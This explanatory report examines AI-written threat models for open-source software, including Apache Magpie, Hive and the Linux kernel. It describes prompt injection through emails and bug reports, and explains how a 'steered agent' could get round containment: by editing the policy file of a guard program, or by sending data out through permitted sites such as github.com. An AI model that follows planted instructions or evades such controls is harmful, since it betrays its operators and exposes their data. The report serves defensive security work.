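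The most common defect in the threat descriptions was overclaiming, including references to components that the application didn't have. A maintainer who knows the software should notice an invented component quickly, but omissions are harder to judge. The raters scored completeness, but without an independent list of threats they could only say whether a draft seemed complete. ThreatForest also listed exactly 12 threats for every application, from a chatbot to a car factory's systems, which suggests that the number came from the tool's design rather than from the threats each application faced.

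AI raters may also miss the same errors as the drafting model. As a check, the researchers had a model from a different family score a sample, and it gave higher scores than the panel. The panel was therefore probably not inflating the scores, although both could have missed the same errors. The researchers warn against applying the figures to large production systems, since they chose applications small enough for an expert to review in one sitting. A newer model would probably be more accurate, but nobody seems to have rerun the test with one.

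*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of expert disagreement by using software with known flaws. The researchers chose two applications that programmers had deliberately made vulnerable so that people could practise finding the flaws. One was a cloud application with seven known flaws, and the other was a banking application with 63. The researchers gave their own tool, ThreMoLIA, diagrams and descriptions of each application, but not the list of flaws. ThreMoLIA used GPT-5, a 2025 model. They gave the same diagrams to Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, an established program based on STRIDE.

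An expert then checked whether at least one threat on each list described the flaw or the condition that made it exploitable. At its best, ThreMoLIA covered 65 of the 70 flaws, or 93%, and Microsoft's tool covered 39, or 56%. Much of the difference came from newer kinds of software. For example, ThreMoLIA covered all ten flaws in the banking application's AI customer-support feature, while Microsoft's tool covered none.

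This is the strongest result in favour of AI drafts, because the flaws are real. But it measures only recall. ThreMoLIA uses a model to remove threats that appear to be invented, and the researchers accepted all remaining threats as valid, even those that matched no flaw in the application, so a tool that listed every common attack would do well. The best score combines two runs on the banking application, and neither run covered more than 54 of the 63 flaws. People also build practice applications around well-known mistakes, which are probably easier to anticipate than an unusual flaw in an unusual design. GPT-5 may have seen the applications during training, although the researchers renamed them to reduce the risk.

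These studies all scored lists of threats. None tested the parts of a threat model that matter most in triage, which in a draft like JMeter's are the promises, disclaimed properties and exclusions. A high score for finding threats doesn't show that an assistant can tell a deliberate exclusion from an oversight.

### Limits of the model and limits of its information

A drafter can miss a threat because it reasons badly or lacks information it needs. A better model helps with poor reasoning, but someone has to supply the missing information.

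The banking application shows both kinds of limit. With only a diagram of how data moves through the system, ThreMoLIA covered 46 of the 63 flaws. With some project documentation as well, it covered 54, so missing information probably caused at least some of the earlier misses. With still more documentation, it covered 52. Together, the last two runs covered 58, so the final run added four flaws but missed six that the previous one had found. Missing information can't easily explain those six, because the model had more documentation than before.

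Siddiq, Sekerak and colleagues (2025) tested five models, including GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on tasks ranging from multiple-choice questions to designing secure software (*Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models*). The models were good at recalling facts and recognising known vulnerabilities, but much worse at evaluating a system's architecture or designing a secure one. Threat modelling relies heavily on that kind of judgement. But most of these models were small or cheap even for 2025, and current ones may have closed much of the gap.

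The results also vary from run to run. *Lessons from Threat Modeling Intensive With AI*, a Shostack + Friends Blog post about a training course, describes a student who gave ChatGPT the same prompt three times and got 20 threats on one run and 44 on another. The system hadn't changed, so at least one list was incomplete or padded. Running a model several times and combining the results can help, as it did for the banking application. *Benchmarking the effectiveness of multi-agent LLMs in collaborative privacy threat modeling* (Bissoli, Mollaeefar and Ranise, 2026) found that several AI agents discussing a system could produce more accurate and complete lists of privacy threats. Both methods give people more to read or add to the cost.

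Better models should make fewer of these errors, and fewer like the wrong version number in the Unomi draft, which the assistant could have checked in the repository.

A strong model can describe several attacks that follow from the email agent's missing approval step, but the code doesn't show what the team intended, or whether a customer has connected the agent to a payroll system. An assistant with access to old discussions or deployment guides could sometimes find the answer there, but not if the team never decided.

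A model may produce a convincing threat model even when it has little information about the system. *Structured but Fragile*, from August 2026, describes an experiment in which four language models reconstructed attack graphs, which map how an attacker could move through a system, from less and less information. The experiment followed an earlier observation that frontier models could write coherent defence plans from just a description of the threat and a list of available protections, apparently by inferring the likely course of the attack. This ability is useful when the system is typical, but when the system is unusual it can produce a plausible account that doesn't match it.

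When information is missing, it is better for the AI to ask for it than to guess. ThreatForest has an optional step in which an AI interviewer asks how far the application is from deployment and follows up on the answers, and Apache's drafts end with numbered questions for the maintainers. None of these studies compared drafts by the same model for the same repository with and without the owners' answers, so nobody knows how much of the remaining error is due to missing information. It also appears that nobody has published a comparable benchmark of how well the newest models write threat models for whole systems. The older scores probably understate how well the newest models reason, but they are less out of date where the problem was missing information.

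### A credible but bad threat model

In *Claude Opus 4.7 and Threat Modeling* (Shostack + Friends Blog, May 2026), Adam Shostack, who developed the four questions, criticised a threat model written by a more recent AI model. The prompt, taken from a Tom's Hardware article, asked the AI to act as a senior security researcher, look for weaknesses in some code, explain the risk in a threat model, and show how to fix each problem.

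Claude's answer looks competent. It reports four main problems in a small web application, including plain-text passwords and a database query open to SQL injection, and adds a fifth, a debugging mode left on. It then lists the "assets at risk" and the "likely attackers".

Shostack called the result "exactly credible enough to convince a non-expert that it's fine" and considered it a bad threat model. He objected partly to the method, since modern practice starts from the four questions and Claude started from assets and attackers. The more serious complaint is that the list of assets mixes different kinds of things. It includes the user database, which an attacker might want, and unsafe deserialization, which is a way to attack a program that rebuilds objects from data it shouldn't trust. Claude listed deserialization as the route by which the application's integrity could fail, but Shostack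 said it was almost certainly not the only one.

A reader can check whether each listed problem is real (precision), but cannot tell from the list what is missing. If Claude had drawn the application's parts and trust boundaries and gone through them one by one, a reader could have noticed, for example, that nobody had considered the database connection. Shostack wrote that it is hard to know what a better threat model would have found.

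The problems Claude reported are serious and common, and fixing them would make the software safer. The prompt was mainly a request for a code audit and did not include the four questions. Apache's rubric, which requires trust boundaries, assumptions and disclaimed properties, would probably have prevented much of the confusion. This is also only one answer to one prompt, and Shostack sells training in threat modelling and advertised courses in the same post. Shostack attributes the problem to a shortage of good threat models in the training data, which is plausible but untested.

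The training course offers some support for the warning about non-experts. Some students who reviewed AI-written threat models there said that before the course they would have accepted them as good. Others received more than 50 pages, and the instructors found that nobody wanted to review the output. Shostack still teaches people how to use AI for this work, but advises that developers should know enough about threat modelling to notice when an answer is odd.

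### The usual alternative

The best argument for AI drafts is that most projects would otherwise have no threat model. Leo and colleagues cite industry surveys in which organisations skip threat modelling or do it only for their most critical systems. Grofsky cites a survey in which only 10% of IT leaders were confident that their threat modelling covered most of their applications. Volunteer projects are unlikely to do better, since Ayala and Garcia found even a basic security policy in only 7% of popular repositories.

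Time and money are a large part of the reason. According to Leo and colleagues, a manual session usually takes 90 to 120 minutes and needs several people from different teams, and most sizeable systems need more than one session. Their single request to Claude took about seven minutes and cost $1.33. That doesn't include the time people spend reviewing the draft, but even with a few hours of review, a small team could produce a threat model that it would never have written from scratch.

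An expert would find more threats, but such a team wasn't going to hire one, so the right comparison is between the draft and no threat model at all. If the email agent's maintainers have never considered what a hostile message could do, a draft that finds six of ten threats gives them six problems to work on, though they also spend some time reading its six false or doubtful entries. A draft can also give maintainers something concrete to correct, as it did at JMeter, where the review drew attention to a weakness in the software itself.

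This argument works best for lists of threats, where a wrong entry mostly wastes time. It is weaker for exclusions. Without a threat model, a maintainer has to consider the report about the stolen tax returns on its merits. If an unchecked exclusion leads the maintainer to close that report, the users would have been better off with no threat model.

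## What should a threat model of an AI system promise and disclaim?

The studies of AI-written threat models scored lists of threats and left out promises and disclaimers, so a finished document is a better guide to writing those. The threat model of Apache Magpie, which its maintainers last revised in November 2026, is unusually detailed. Magpie is a library of skills for coding assistants that software maintainers use to handle security reports, review code changes and prepare releases. According to Apache Magpie's *Still manually triaging security reports?*, the maintainers of Apache Airflow, which schedules data-processing jobs, use it to investigate security reports and prepare fixes. Any stranger can send such a report, and a model on the maintainer's computer will read it, so Magpie faces much the same danger as the email agent.

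It is unclear from the public record whether an AI drafted the threat model. The change log has four entries, none of which lists a person or an AI model as the author. An AI may well have helped, since Magpie includes skills for preparing security models. The project bans AI co-author lines on its commits, so their absence isn't evidence that no AI was involved. A member of the project's management committee did answer 11 open questions about the draft. The document is therefore useful as an example of what to write, but not as evidence of what a coding assistant can produce.

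### A model that outsiders can steer

Magpie's maintainers first set out how far they trust each participant. They trust the operator, the maintainer running Magpie, but not the people who write bug reports, emails and code changes. They call the AI model a "semi-trusted executor" because it follows instructions but can make mistakes, and text from outside can steer it.

They then add a "steered agent" to the list of attackers, which is the model itself after it has read malicious text and started to follow the instructions in it. A steered agent can write any command and change any file that its sandbox lets it change. A sandbox limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. The agent can act outside it only if the operator approves or a few control programs beyond the agent's reach allow it.

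With this attacker on the list, the maintainers assume that prompt injection has succeeded and work out what the software would then allow, so they don't need to estimate how often it succeeds. A promise about the control programs should hold however often the model resists planted instructions, and also when the model makes a mistake. Apache Magpie quotes the documentation of one control program, agent-guard, in which "an injected instruction and an honest mistake are treated identically".

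The most important trust boundary here is between the model and the control programs. Everything the model writes, including commands and files, is untrusted input to those programs. In the email agent, the equivalent boundary is where the model passes a command to the operating system.

### What code enforces and what the model is told

Some of Magpie's protections are in code. One control program, vetted-ops, performs only operations from a fixed list and reads the repository name from a policy file, so the model can't choose a different repository. Another blocks any container (an isolated environment for running software) that would run with special privileges. With the recommended secure setup, the agent can't read files that hold passwords and access keys. A reviewer can test each of these protections without a model by sending hostile input directly to the program that enforces it.

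Other protections are only instructions. Apache Magpie asks people who write skills to include a standard paragraph in every step that reads outside text, reminding the model that the text is data and telling it to report to the user anything that looks like an order. The project also tests whether models do what the skills require, and its *skill-evals* lists 167 test cases for the setup skill alone. The reminders and tests probably make failures rarer, but they can't stop a model once an attacker has steered it. The maintainers admit this in their first disclaimer, which says they don't guarantee that the model will follow a skill.

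The threat model doesn't fully separate the two kinds of protection. For example, the maintainers promise that one method of installing Magpie will stop if someone has moved the label that marks the approved version of the code, and they rate a violation as high severity. But they also note that the agent performs this check by following a skill and that "no code enforces it". If a researcher reports that the model skipped the check, the report falls under both the promise and the disclaimer about models that don't follow skills. Triagers following Magpie's order check the disclaimers first, so they could close the report as BY-DESIGN.

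The promise that a project's own settings can't weaken Magpie's safety rules has the same problem, because the model applies that rule too. The maintainers avoided such conflicts in several other disclaimers by adding a sentence on what the disclaimer does not cover, and the first disclaimer needs one as well. It would also help to mark whether code, the model or a person upholds each promise.

One of the most important promises is that every action that changes something outside Magpie will wait for the operator's approval, and this promise depends on a person to uphold it. The maintainers call the human reviewer the final defence and acknowledge that an operator who approves everything without reading it removes that defence. For nearly all skills that make such changes, they also treat turning off the approval prompts as an unsupported configuration. The software does not detect this,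 so an operator who turns off the prompts to save time loses the protection and may not learn that related vulnerability reports will now be closed.

The email agent's maintainers could likewise promise that the command runner will accept only five listed commands, whatever the model requests. They could disclaim any guarantee that the model will ignore instructions in an email, and add that the line in the prompt telling it to ignore them does not prevent it from following them.

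### Promising only what exists

Magpie's threat model has 36 promises, and the maintainers have narrowed several to what the software does today. One concerns access keys, which Magpie should send only over encrypted connections and never pass to another site. The maintainers want every component that connects to an outside service to follow this rule, but they promise it for only eight named components. A report about any other component counts as a MODEL-GAP and goes to the maintainers for a decision, so triagers can't use the narrower promise as a reason to close it.

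They also promise that all released code has gone through a pull request and passed its automatic checks. They don't promise that a second person reviewed it, because the project has suspended that requirement for now. They list a rule for future tools that apply patches, but record it as a design requirement because no such tool exists yet.

An older part of the document, which the maintainers kept as an appendix, is less careful. It lists a quarterly staged attack on the system among the project's commitments but states elsewhere that nobody has scheduled one. A reader who saw only the commitments would expect more testing than the project does. Since the author is unknown, this can't count as an AI's mistake.

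A coding assistant asked for the email agent's security policy might write "We respond to all reports within 48 hours" because many policies contain such a line, but nothing in the code shows whether three volunteers can meet that deadline. There seems to be no documented case of a project failing to keep a response time that an AI had written for it. The nearest case with a known AI co-author is JMeter's unenforced promise about opening test plans, a gap that JMeter's maintainers had recorded themselves.

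### Disclaimers and false friends

Magpie's threat model contains 17 disclaimers. For about ten of them, the maintainers name a "false friend", a feature that a user might mistake for the missing protection. The table lists five of these, with a precaution for each.

| Feature | What a user might assume | What the maintainers disclaim | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns that forbid certain shell commands | The agent can't run those commands | The patterns are only advisory | Rely on the list of permitted network addresses |
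| agent-guard, which checks commands | It works as a sandbox | It won't stop a command that reads the user's private keys | Use the secure setup |
| egress-gateway, which filters network traffic | Data can't leave the computer | Data can still leave through a permitted site such as github.com | Limit what the agent's access keys allow |
| sandbox-lint, which checks the sandbox settings | The sandbox is on and correctly set up | It checks only the settings that ship with the project | Check any local changes separately |
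| Codes that replace personal details | Nobody can recover the details | Someone who guesses a name can confirm the guess | Treat the codes as personal data |

The features in the first column all do something useful, which is why users may trust them too much. A "gateway" sounds like a barrier, and a list of forbidden commands looks like a ban. A disclaimer that didn't mention such a feature could be true and still mislead users.

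Specific disclaimers also help people who build Magpie into something larger. According to the Apache Software Foundation's guidance on security models, anyone who deploys software should ideally write a threat model for the whole system, using the security models of its parts as input. A company using Magpie can use the line about github.com to decide whether to permit that site, and a researcher who reads it can look for a different flaw.

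Magpie can use a second AI model to review a code change, and some of these reviewers can read files outside the folder they receive. The maintainers have left open whether to prevent this or disclaim protection against it. Until they decide, triagers must pass any report about it to the maintainers.

### "Experimental, use at your own risk"

A general disclaimer is much easier to write. An earlier APISIX threat model called a feature "premature" if the project had added it within the past six months or declared it experimental. The security policy did not "normally" cover premature features. APISIX has since adopted a new threat model, last revised in May 2026.

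The old rule helped cautious users, who could look up when the project had added a feature and avoid it until it was six months old. But they couldn't tell which protection was missing, so they couldn't replace it. Anyone who needed the feature had to accept an unknown risk or go without. The word "normally" caused a different problem for researchers, who couldn't predict whether the project would accept a report about a serious flaw in a five-month-old feature.

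"Experimental, use at your own risk" is worse, since it doesn't set a date. With that line in their security policy, the email agent's maintainers could close the report about the stolen tax returns, a report about a leaked password, or nearly any other report. Their users would learn only that the maintainers accept no blame. Users could act on a warning of about the same length, such as "The agent may follow instructions in an email, so don't give it access to private files."

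Magpie's maintainers still make some general exclusions. They list two experimental modes as unsupported, and their triage order includes an unsupported component among the first grounds for closing a report. Because the list names the modes, users can avoid them, but the maintainers would give a report of a serious flaw in one the same answer as a report of a trivial flaw.

### Testing the exclusions against old bugs

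Magpie's maintainers tested the draft blind on about 40 past items. Three of its claims were worded so broadly that they would have led the maintainers to close reports of problems the project went on to fix.

The list of unsupported components included the developers' own tools, one of which had followed file shortcuts out of the sandbox. The maintainers now treat the tools as supported because contributors run them on their own computers.

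Another was the disclaimer about forbidden commands. The patterns for shell commands are only advisory, but the draft wording also covered the rules that stop the agent from editing certain files with its built-in tools, which are real controls. The project had already fixed some of those rules that didn't work.

The remaining failure concerned vetted-ops, the program with the fixed list of operations. It can permit different operations for each skill, but the maintainers disclaim these limits because a determined agent could get round them. The disclaimer's first wording also covered the policy file that sets the program's rules. The project had fixed a flaw that let the agent edit this file. A steered agent could have used that flaw to change the rules meant to contain it.

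Both disclaimers were correct about one feature but accidentally included the one next to it. A maintainer reading either one quickly would probably have agreed with it, because its main claim was true.

After review, the maintainers narrowed two more claims. One disclaimer would have excluded failures of a filter that stops one project from touching another's containers, although the maintainers promise that the filter works. The other claim, a rule excluding failures in third-party software, could have been used to close a report that a malicious package had escaped Magpie's own containment. The past issues hadn't exposed either problem, presumably because none depended on the wording in question. In total, three of the 17 disclaimers and two other exclusions needed narrowing.

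The exercise also turned up fixed problems that no promise covered, so the maintainers added five. They then ran every fixed issue through the revised document, and none led to a closed report. This second result is weaker evidence than the first, because the maintainers had just rewritten the document to fit those issues. Nearly all the past items were real problems, so the test also shows little about whether the threat model would help triagers close reports that should be closed.

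Even so, this is probably the most useful check in the document, and other projects can copy it with little effort. Magpie's maintainers also require it for future changes. If a proposed change would close a report of something the project once fixed, they must narrow the change before adopting it. A new project like the email agent has no old reports, but its team could invent some, starting with the one about the tax returns.

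### Finding threats that nobody has reported

A project's old bugs can't reveal kinds of threats it has never met. Threat modelling methods are supposed to help find those threats, but the ones designed for AI systems have large gaps. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three of these methods to a small company's product. It reads customers' emails and attachments with language models and produces market reports, so it resembles the email agent. The researchers compared the results with a list of ten common risks in language-model applications from OWASP, a software security nonprofit. Nine of the ten applied to this product.

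All three methods identified poisoned data, leaks of sensitive information, and attacks that use up computing resources. Two also identified prompt injection. None identified a threat in the other five categories, which included weaknesses in third-party components and "excessive agency", OWASP's term for giving a model more power than is safe.

Magpie's steered agent is designed to cover the missing category. Someone using only these methods might record that an email can hijack the model without asking what the hijacked model could do next. Magpie's maintainers also list a compromised source of Magpie's own code as an attacker, which covers part of the gap on third-party components.

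The company's developers still found the results useful. Seven of them rated the methods, and one called prompt injection "a real eye-opener". They rated ThreatFinderAI, the only method with a software tool, highest. But they had only read a report about the methods and had not used them. The study also covers only one system, and the researchers had to use their own judgment to match threats to OWASP categories.

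Measuring such work is hard when nobody agrees on the right answers. Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov (2025) noted the lack of an agreed benchmark in *ThreMoLIA*, which first proposed the tool that later did well on the deliberately vulnerable applications. In *PriMod4AI*, Savaliya, Aufschläger and colleagues (2026) had the same difficulty with privacy threats. For each data flow in a system, their tool looks up the most relevant entries in two collections of known threats and gives them to a language model with a description of the flow. One collection covers general privacy problems, and the other covers attacks on AI models, such as working out whether a particular person's data was in the training set.

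The researchers ran the tool with two openly available models on a face recognition system and a self-driving car. It found 78% to 85% of the general privacy problems that an older AI tool had found, counted by category for each data flow. It also listed attacks on AI models that the older tool doesn't cover. The researchers had no expert answer key for those attacks, so they measured how often the two models agreed. Raw agreement was 78% for face recognition and 72% for the car.

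They took this as a sign that the models were mostly not inventing threats. That doesn't follow, because both models had the same collections to draw on and could have repeated the same irrelevant entry. The agreement is also lower than reported. The paper gives Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, as 0.75 and 0.69, but for yes-or-no judgements its raw figures and formula allow at most about 0.58 and 0.47.

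*Threat Modeling with LLMs*, a 2026 blog post about research at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a much smaller trial that did have an answer key. The trial tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on a sample application that uses generative AI to write newsletters. The main finding was that models "often invent context". Given only a description of the system, they filled in details of its design and produced a threat model that sounded plausible but was naive.

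The researcher built a tool that interviews the developer until a second AI decides it has enough detail. A person then checks the draft, including its assumptions and the likely attackers.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Recall for machine-learning threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tool, with human checks | 46% | 86% | 100% |
| AI-generated background and developer's answers | 75% | 43% | 60% |
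| AI-generated background only | 67% | 29% | 40% |
| Developer's answers only | 33% | 14% | 20% |
| StrideGPT, an existing tool | 14% | 43% | 20% |

Adding the developer's answers to the AI-generated background improved every score. The full tool found far more threats, but over half of its entries weren't in the answer key. It also searched for chains of threats across several components, so the human checks may not explain all of the increase.

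These percentages come from very few threats. The general recall figures are all multiples of one seventh, and those for machine learning are multiples of one fifth, so the key probably contained about seven general threats and five specific to machine learning. One more correct answer would have raised general recall by 14 points. The researcher chose not to publish the work formally, partly because the sample was too small and the trial didn't measure whether developers saved time.

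The other reason was that better models might make the interview unnecessary. The researcher suspects that a current coding agent reading the repository on its own would match or beat the full tool. That is plausible for the design details the older model invented, since the agent could look them up. It is less likely for disclaimers, which depend on what the newsletter's owners have decided.

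## What happens when the draft decides which reports count as vulnerabilities?

When someone reports a flaw, what happens next depends on whether the threat model omits the threat or wrongly excludes it. If it omits the threat, the report matches no entry, and under Apache's rubric the triager marks it MODEL-GAP and passes it to the maintainers, who have to think about it. If it wrongly excludes the threat, the triager has a written reason to close the report, and the maintainers may never see it.

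A wrong exclusion can also do harm before anyone sends a report, because researchers read the list to decide what is worth their time and a scanner may skip the excluded code. It is also harder to notice than a missing threat, because it gets rid of the report that would have exposed the mistake.

Omissions can still be serious. If the email agent's team never thinks of hostile messages, it won't build protection against them, and that is worse than mishandling a report. A project with no exclusions also has problems, because its volunteers must investigate every false alarm. But once reports are arriving, a wrong exclusion usually does more harm than an omission of the same size.

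Two large projects, Apache Hive and the Linux kernel, received new lists of exclusions in mid-2026. An AI drafted Hive's list and a person typed the kernel's, and both needed corrections.

### The Hive Metastore

Companies use Hive to run database queries over very large collections of files. Users normally send their queries to a service called HiveServer2, which checks who they are and what they may see. Another service, the Metastore, keeps track of the tables and where their data is stored.

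On 11 June, Potiuk (2026) offered Hive's maintainers a draft in *Add security threat model (THREAT_MODEL.md) + SECURITY.md/AGENTS.md discoverability*. Claude Opus 4.8 had written the draft from the Apache rubric and inferred that the Metastore runs inside a network that the operator controls and outsiders can't reach. Claude tagged this as an inference and asked the maintainers about it in its first question.

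The inference also shaped the draft's list of known false alarms. One entry covered the complaint that the Metastore "has no authorization", meaning it doesn't check what its callers are allowed to do. Claude made the answer conditional, which was more careful than excluding the report outright. The report would be valid if the maintainers intended the Metastore to check its callers, and out of scope if they regarded it as a trusted service behind the network's defences.

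Claude was less careful in the draft's AGENTS.md. Under the heading "Key scoping facts", it wrote, without a tag or condition, that the Metastore is assumed to run inside an operator-controlled perimeter. AGENTS.md is the first file a scanner reads in Apache's chain, so the scanner would have read the guess stated as fact before it reached the question.

It was a reasonable guess. Apache Hive noted in a 2025 advisory about a Metastore flaw that only a handful of applications can reach the service in most real deployments. Apache Impala's *Securing the Hive Metastore Database*, a guide for a related query program, recommends allowing access only from the HiveServer2 server.

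But other evidence counted against it. Apache Hive's *Storage Based Authorization in the Metastore Server* lists the settings that turn on permission checks in the Metastore itself, which would have little purpose if every caller were trusted. Hive had also published advisories for at least two flaws exploited by calling the Metastore, including the one from 2025. Neither would have counted as a vulnerability if all such callers were outside the threat model. A test against old bugs, like the one Magpie's maintainers ran, would probably have revealed the conflict.

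A Hive maintainer, okumin, settled the question within a week. okumin wrote that "direct metastore access should be in scope" because other programs, such as the data-processing system Apache Spark, connect to the Metastore directly, and later added that the protection belongs in the application, not the network. Potiuk then pushed a revision, also generated by Claude, under which a real gap in the Metastore's permission checks counts as a valid vulnerability.

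### One report under both versions

A flaw in Hive's advisories shows what the change means. Large tables are often divided into partitions, such as one for each day's sales. According to Apache Hive, the Metastore pasted partition names supplied by callers straight into its database queries. A caller could write a name that made a request for one partition apply to others, and so read, change or empty the wrong data. The flaw could be exploited under the default settings, and Hive fixed it in version 4.2.1.

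Imagine that a researcher reports this flaw with a demonstration that calls the Metastore directly from an ordinary account.

Under the first version, the triager checks whether this attacker is on the list of those in scope. The list includes attackers who send queries to HiveServer2 or intercept network traffic, but none who call the Metastore. A careful triager notices the conditional entry and asks the maintainers, but a hurried one, or an AI that accepts the "key scoping facts" without question, closes the report as OUT-OF-MODEL. Somebody might still fix the bug, but without an advisory, a company that lets Spark users reach its Metastore has no particular reason to upgrade. The researcher could reopen the matter by demonstrating an attack through HiveServer2, since the published advisory mentions indirect routes, but that takes extra work and a willingness to argue.

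The revised version lists a direct caller who exceeds their permissions as an attacker, so the triager marks the report VALID. The maintainers fix the flaw privately and publish an advisory.

The pull request was still a draft when the maintainers discussed it, so neither version was official policy. Review worked in this case, since okumin found the mistake because the assistant had written a question about it and Potiuk had told reviewers to start with the questions.

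### What the correction missed

The revision changed only THREAT_MODEL.md and left the old line about the perimeter in Apache Hive's AGENTS.md. A scanner that reads both files gets the wrong answer from AGENTS.md before the corrected one from THREAT_MODEL.md.

The threat model itself was also only partly corrected. Under its general rule, a report is valid only if it concerns a protection from the section on what Hive promises. That section covers logging in to HiveServer2, permission checks on each SQL statement, and memory safety, but nobody added the Metastore's permission checks. A triager who follows the rule literally could therefore reject the report that the corrected entry describes as valid.

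The Hive draft also leaves out the MODEL-GAP outcome, which is for reports the document doesn't cover. Every report that isn't VALID has to go into one of four OUT-OF-MODEL categories or BY-DESIGN, and AGENTS.md requires the reader to choose exactly one. Without MODEL-GAP, an omission works much like an exclusion. Omissions are less harmful than exclusions only when that outcome is available.

The revision also added an exclusion. Hive ships with a few built-in functions that can run any code, and okumin explained that administrators must block them through a setting or a suitable plugin. Claude relied on this explanation when it wrote that reports about the functions are out of scope as a "non-default-build" unless someone gets past a block the administrator has set up. It tagged the whole entry as coming from okumin. The exclusion broadly fits okumin's explanation, but okumin hadn't chosen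 the "non-default-build" category, and that category looks wrong. If administrators have to block the functions themselves, the dangerous setup is probably the default.

Potiuk left several other points open for the maintainers, including two on which okumin wanted more time or a second opinion. But a maintainer who answers one question about scope can't easily see every sentence that relied on the old answer, or every new sentence an assistant will derive from the new one. The maintainers would need to reread the revised files in full, which is a lot to ask of volunteers who thought they had already dealt with the matter.

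### What the Linux kernel excludes

The Linux kernel is the core of the operating system on most servers and on Android phones. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*, reports to the kernel's private security list rose from two or three a week to between five and ten a day in about two years. Most of the reports were sound, but researchers using similar tools kept finding the same bugs.

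In response, Willy Tarreau, a longtime kernel maintainer, proposed a written threat model. Tarreau (2026) explained in *Documentation*, the patch that added it in May, that automated tools had increased the number of security reports, most of which described ordinary bugs. The team wanted to handle such bugs in public, where more people can test a fix.

The document begins with promises, such as that users without special privileges can keep their files and memory private from each other and can't crash the machine. A much longer list of exclusions follows. It covers outdated kernels, experimental drivers, and debugging features that nobody should use in production. It also covers actions by people who already have the necessary privileges, attacks that work only in a laboratory or need billions of attempts, maliciously written disk contents, fake USB devices, and most attacks that require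 physical access.

Wrongly excluding a bug here does less damage than it would under Hive's draft, because the maintainers still want to hear about it. Under the Linux kernel's threat model, people should still report an excluded problem if the kernel could do better, and developers then handle it as a regular bug. In the accompanying instructions, Tarreau advised anyone who was unsure to report privately, because the team would rather examine a borderline report than miss a real vulnerability. The main harm from a wrong exclusion is therefore that the bug may be discussed in public, where attackers can read about it before users have the fix. Hive's draft has no advice for people who are unsure and no way to handle problems that are worth fixing but aren't vulnerabilities.

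Tarreau also made one rule that depends on how someone found a bug. Anyone who found it with AI must treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find the same bug, often on the same day. They should mention that they have a working demonstration but not post it.

### Arguments over the kernel's wording

Tarreau posted the first full draft on 1 May after typing for three hours. It mostly recorded existing practice. Tarreau described the patches as an attempt to write up recent discussions on the security list, so people had already made the decisions. Several experienced developers then read the text closely, and it still had problems.

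Some were matters of clarity. Khan (2026), in *Documentation*, found one exclusion about restricted user environments hard to parse and asked for examples, which Tarreau added. Others changed the meaning. According to the text added to the kernel on 12 May, only users with the CAP_SYS_ADMIN privilege could change the kernel's configuration. Several other privileges allow similar changes, so someone reading the text literally could have reported an administrator's normal work as a security breach. The file's change history records a correction two days later.

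The biggest disagreement was about USB devices. Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior maintainer, had written that devices built to attack the kernel were a concern only for Android, and that anyone who wanted protection should send a patch. Obenour (2026), in *Documentation*, replied that they are also a concern for Chrome OS and probably for Qubes OS, a security-focused system. Obenour added that tools like Cellebrite, which extracts data from phones, commonly attack the kernel through USB.

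Tarreau accepted that there could be valid reasons to disagree. Tarreau wrote that the kernel trusts the hardware it runs on and that the document was meant to describe the current situation so that reports went to the right place. Obenour suggested sending USB reports to the Android and Chrome OS security teams, who would fix the bugs faster. Tarreau preferred that those teams become co-maintainers of the code they cared about, since patches written in private rarely survive public review.

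Both positions are defensible. A maintainer can't promise protection that nobody has agreed to build, but calling an attack out of scope doesn't help a person whose phone has been seized. Examining the code can't settle the disagreement, because the two sides mostly agreed about what the code does.

The May version excluded fake USB devices as an unrealistic attack, in the same group as attacks that need impossible amounts of memory. That grouping was a poor choice if investigators use such devices in practice. A later version, current in November 2026, excludes them because developers write drivers for devices that follow their specification, and it makes an exception for drivers documented as hardened against hostile input. Users are no better protected by default, but the new reason is more accurate, and the exception gives companies such as Google a specific goal to work towards.

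In June, Safin (2026), in *Documentation*, raised a different kind of objection, that a literal reader of the threat model could report any scheduling unfairness to the private security list. The threat model begins by saying that the kernel lets users get "a fair share" of the machine's resources, but the kernel's scheduler, which divides processor time between programs, is never perfectly fair. Greg KH (2026), in *Documentation*, answered, "Within reason of course, please use your best judgement."

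Safin had also found a possible mistake in the opposite direction. The document calls the kernel's defences against processor flaws "best-effort measures", not a guarantee, so someone could conclude that another flaw like Meltdown, which let programs read protected memory on many processors, was an ordinary bug to discuss in public. Safin doubted that Tarreau meant this. Such a mistake would do much more harm than a few complaints about the scheduler.

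The November text still has both phrases, though it corrects a wrong file name that Safin pointed out in the same message. Kroah-Hartman's answer makes sense when an experienced maintainer reads every report. It helps less when a stranger's AI tool decides whether and where to send one. Kroah-Hartman had earlier wanted the document partly to restrain scanning tools.

The last exclusion in the kernel's list has a similar weakness. Under the heading of functional and performance regressions, the maintainers rule out "any issue that can be mitigated by setting proper permissions and limits". They presumably mean cases like a program that uses up all the memory because no administrator set a limit. Without the heading, the sentence would exclude almost any attack by a local user, since an administrator can mitigate such an attack by not giving that user an account. An assistant that copied this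 line into another project's SECURITY.md could easily leave out the heading.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

The maintainers of a project built on a language model have to settle the same kinds of questions for attacks that may work only some of the time.

The email agent's maintainers might accept a prompt injection report if text in an email causes a command to run without the user's approval or sends a private file out of the computer, and treat the rest as ordinary feedback. This rule would be better than excluding prompt injection altogether, which would save time but also close the report about the stolen tax returns. It would also be better than accepting every report in which the model follows a planted instruction, because the maintainers would then spend their free time on harmless cases, such as emails that make a summary rhyme.

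This still leaves open how often an attack has to work to count as a vulnerability. The kernel's maintainers exclude attacks that need billions of attempts, because someone would notice. For a language model, 15 attempts may be enough, as in OpenAI's harder test of GPT-6 Astra. Two teams could agree on the code and the test result but disagree about whether to call the problem a known limitation or a vulnerability.

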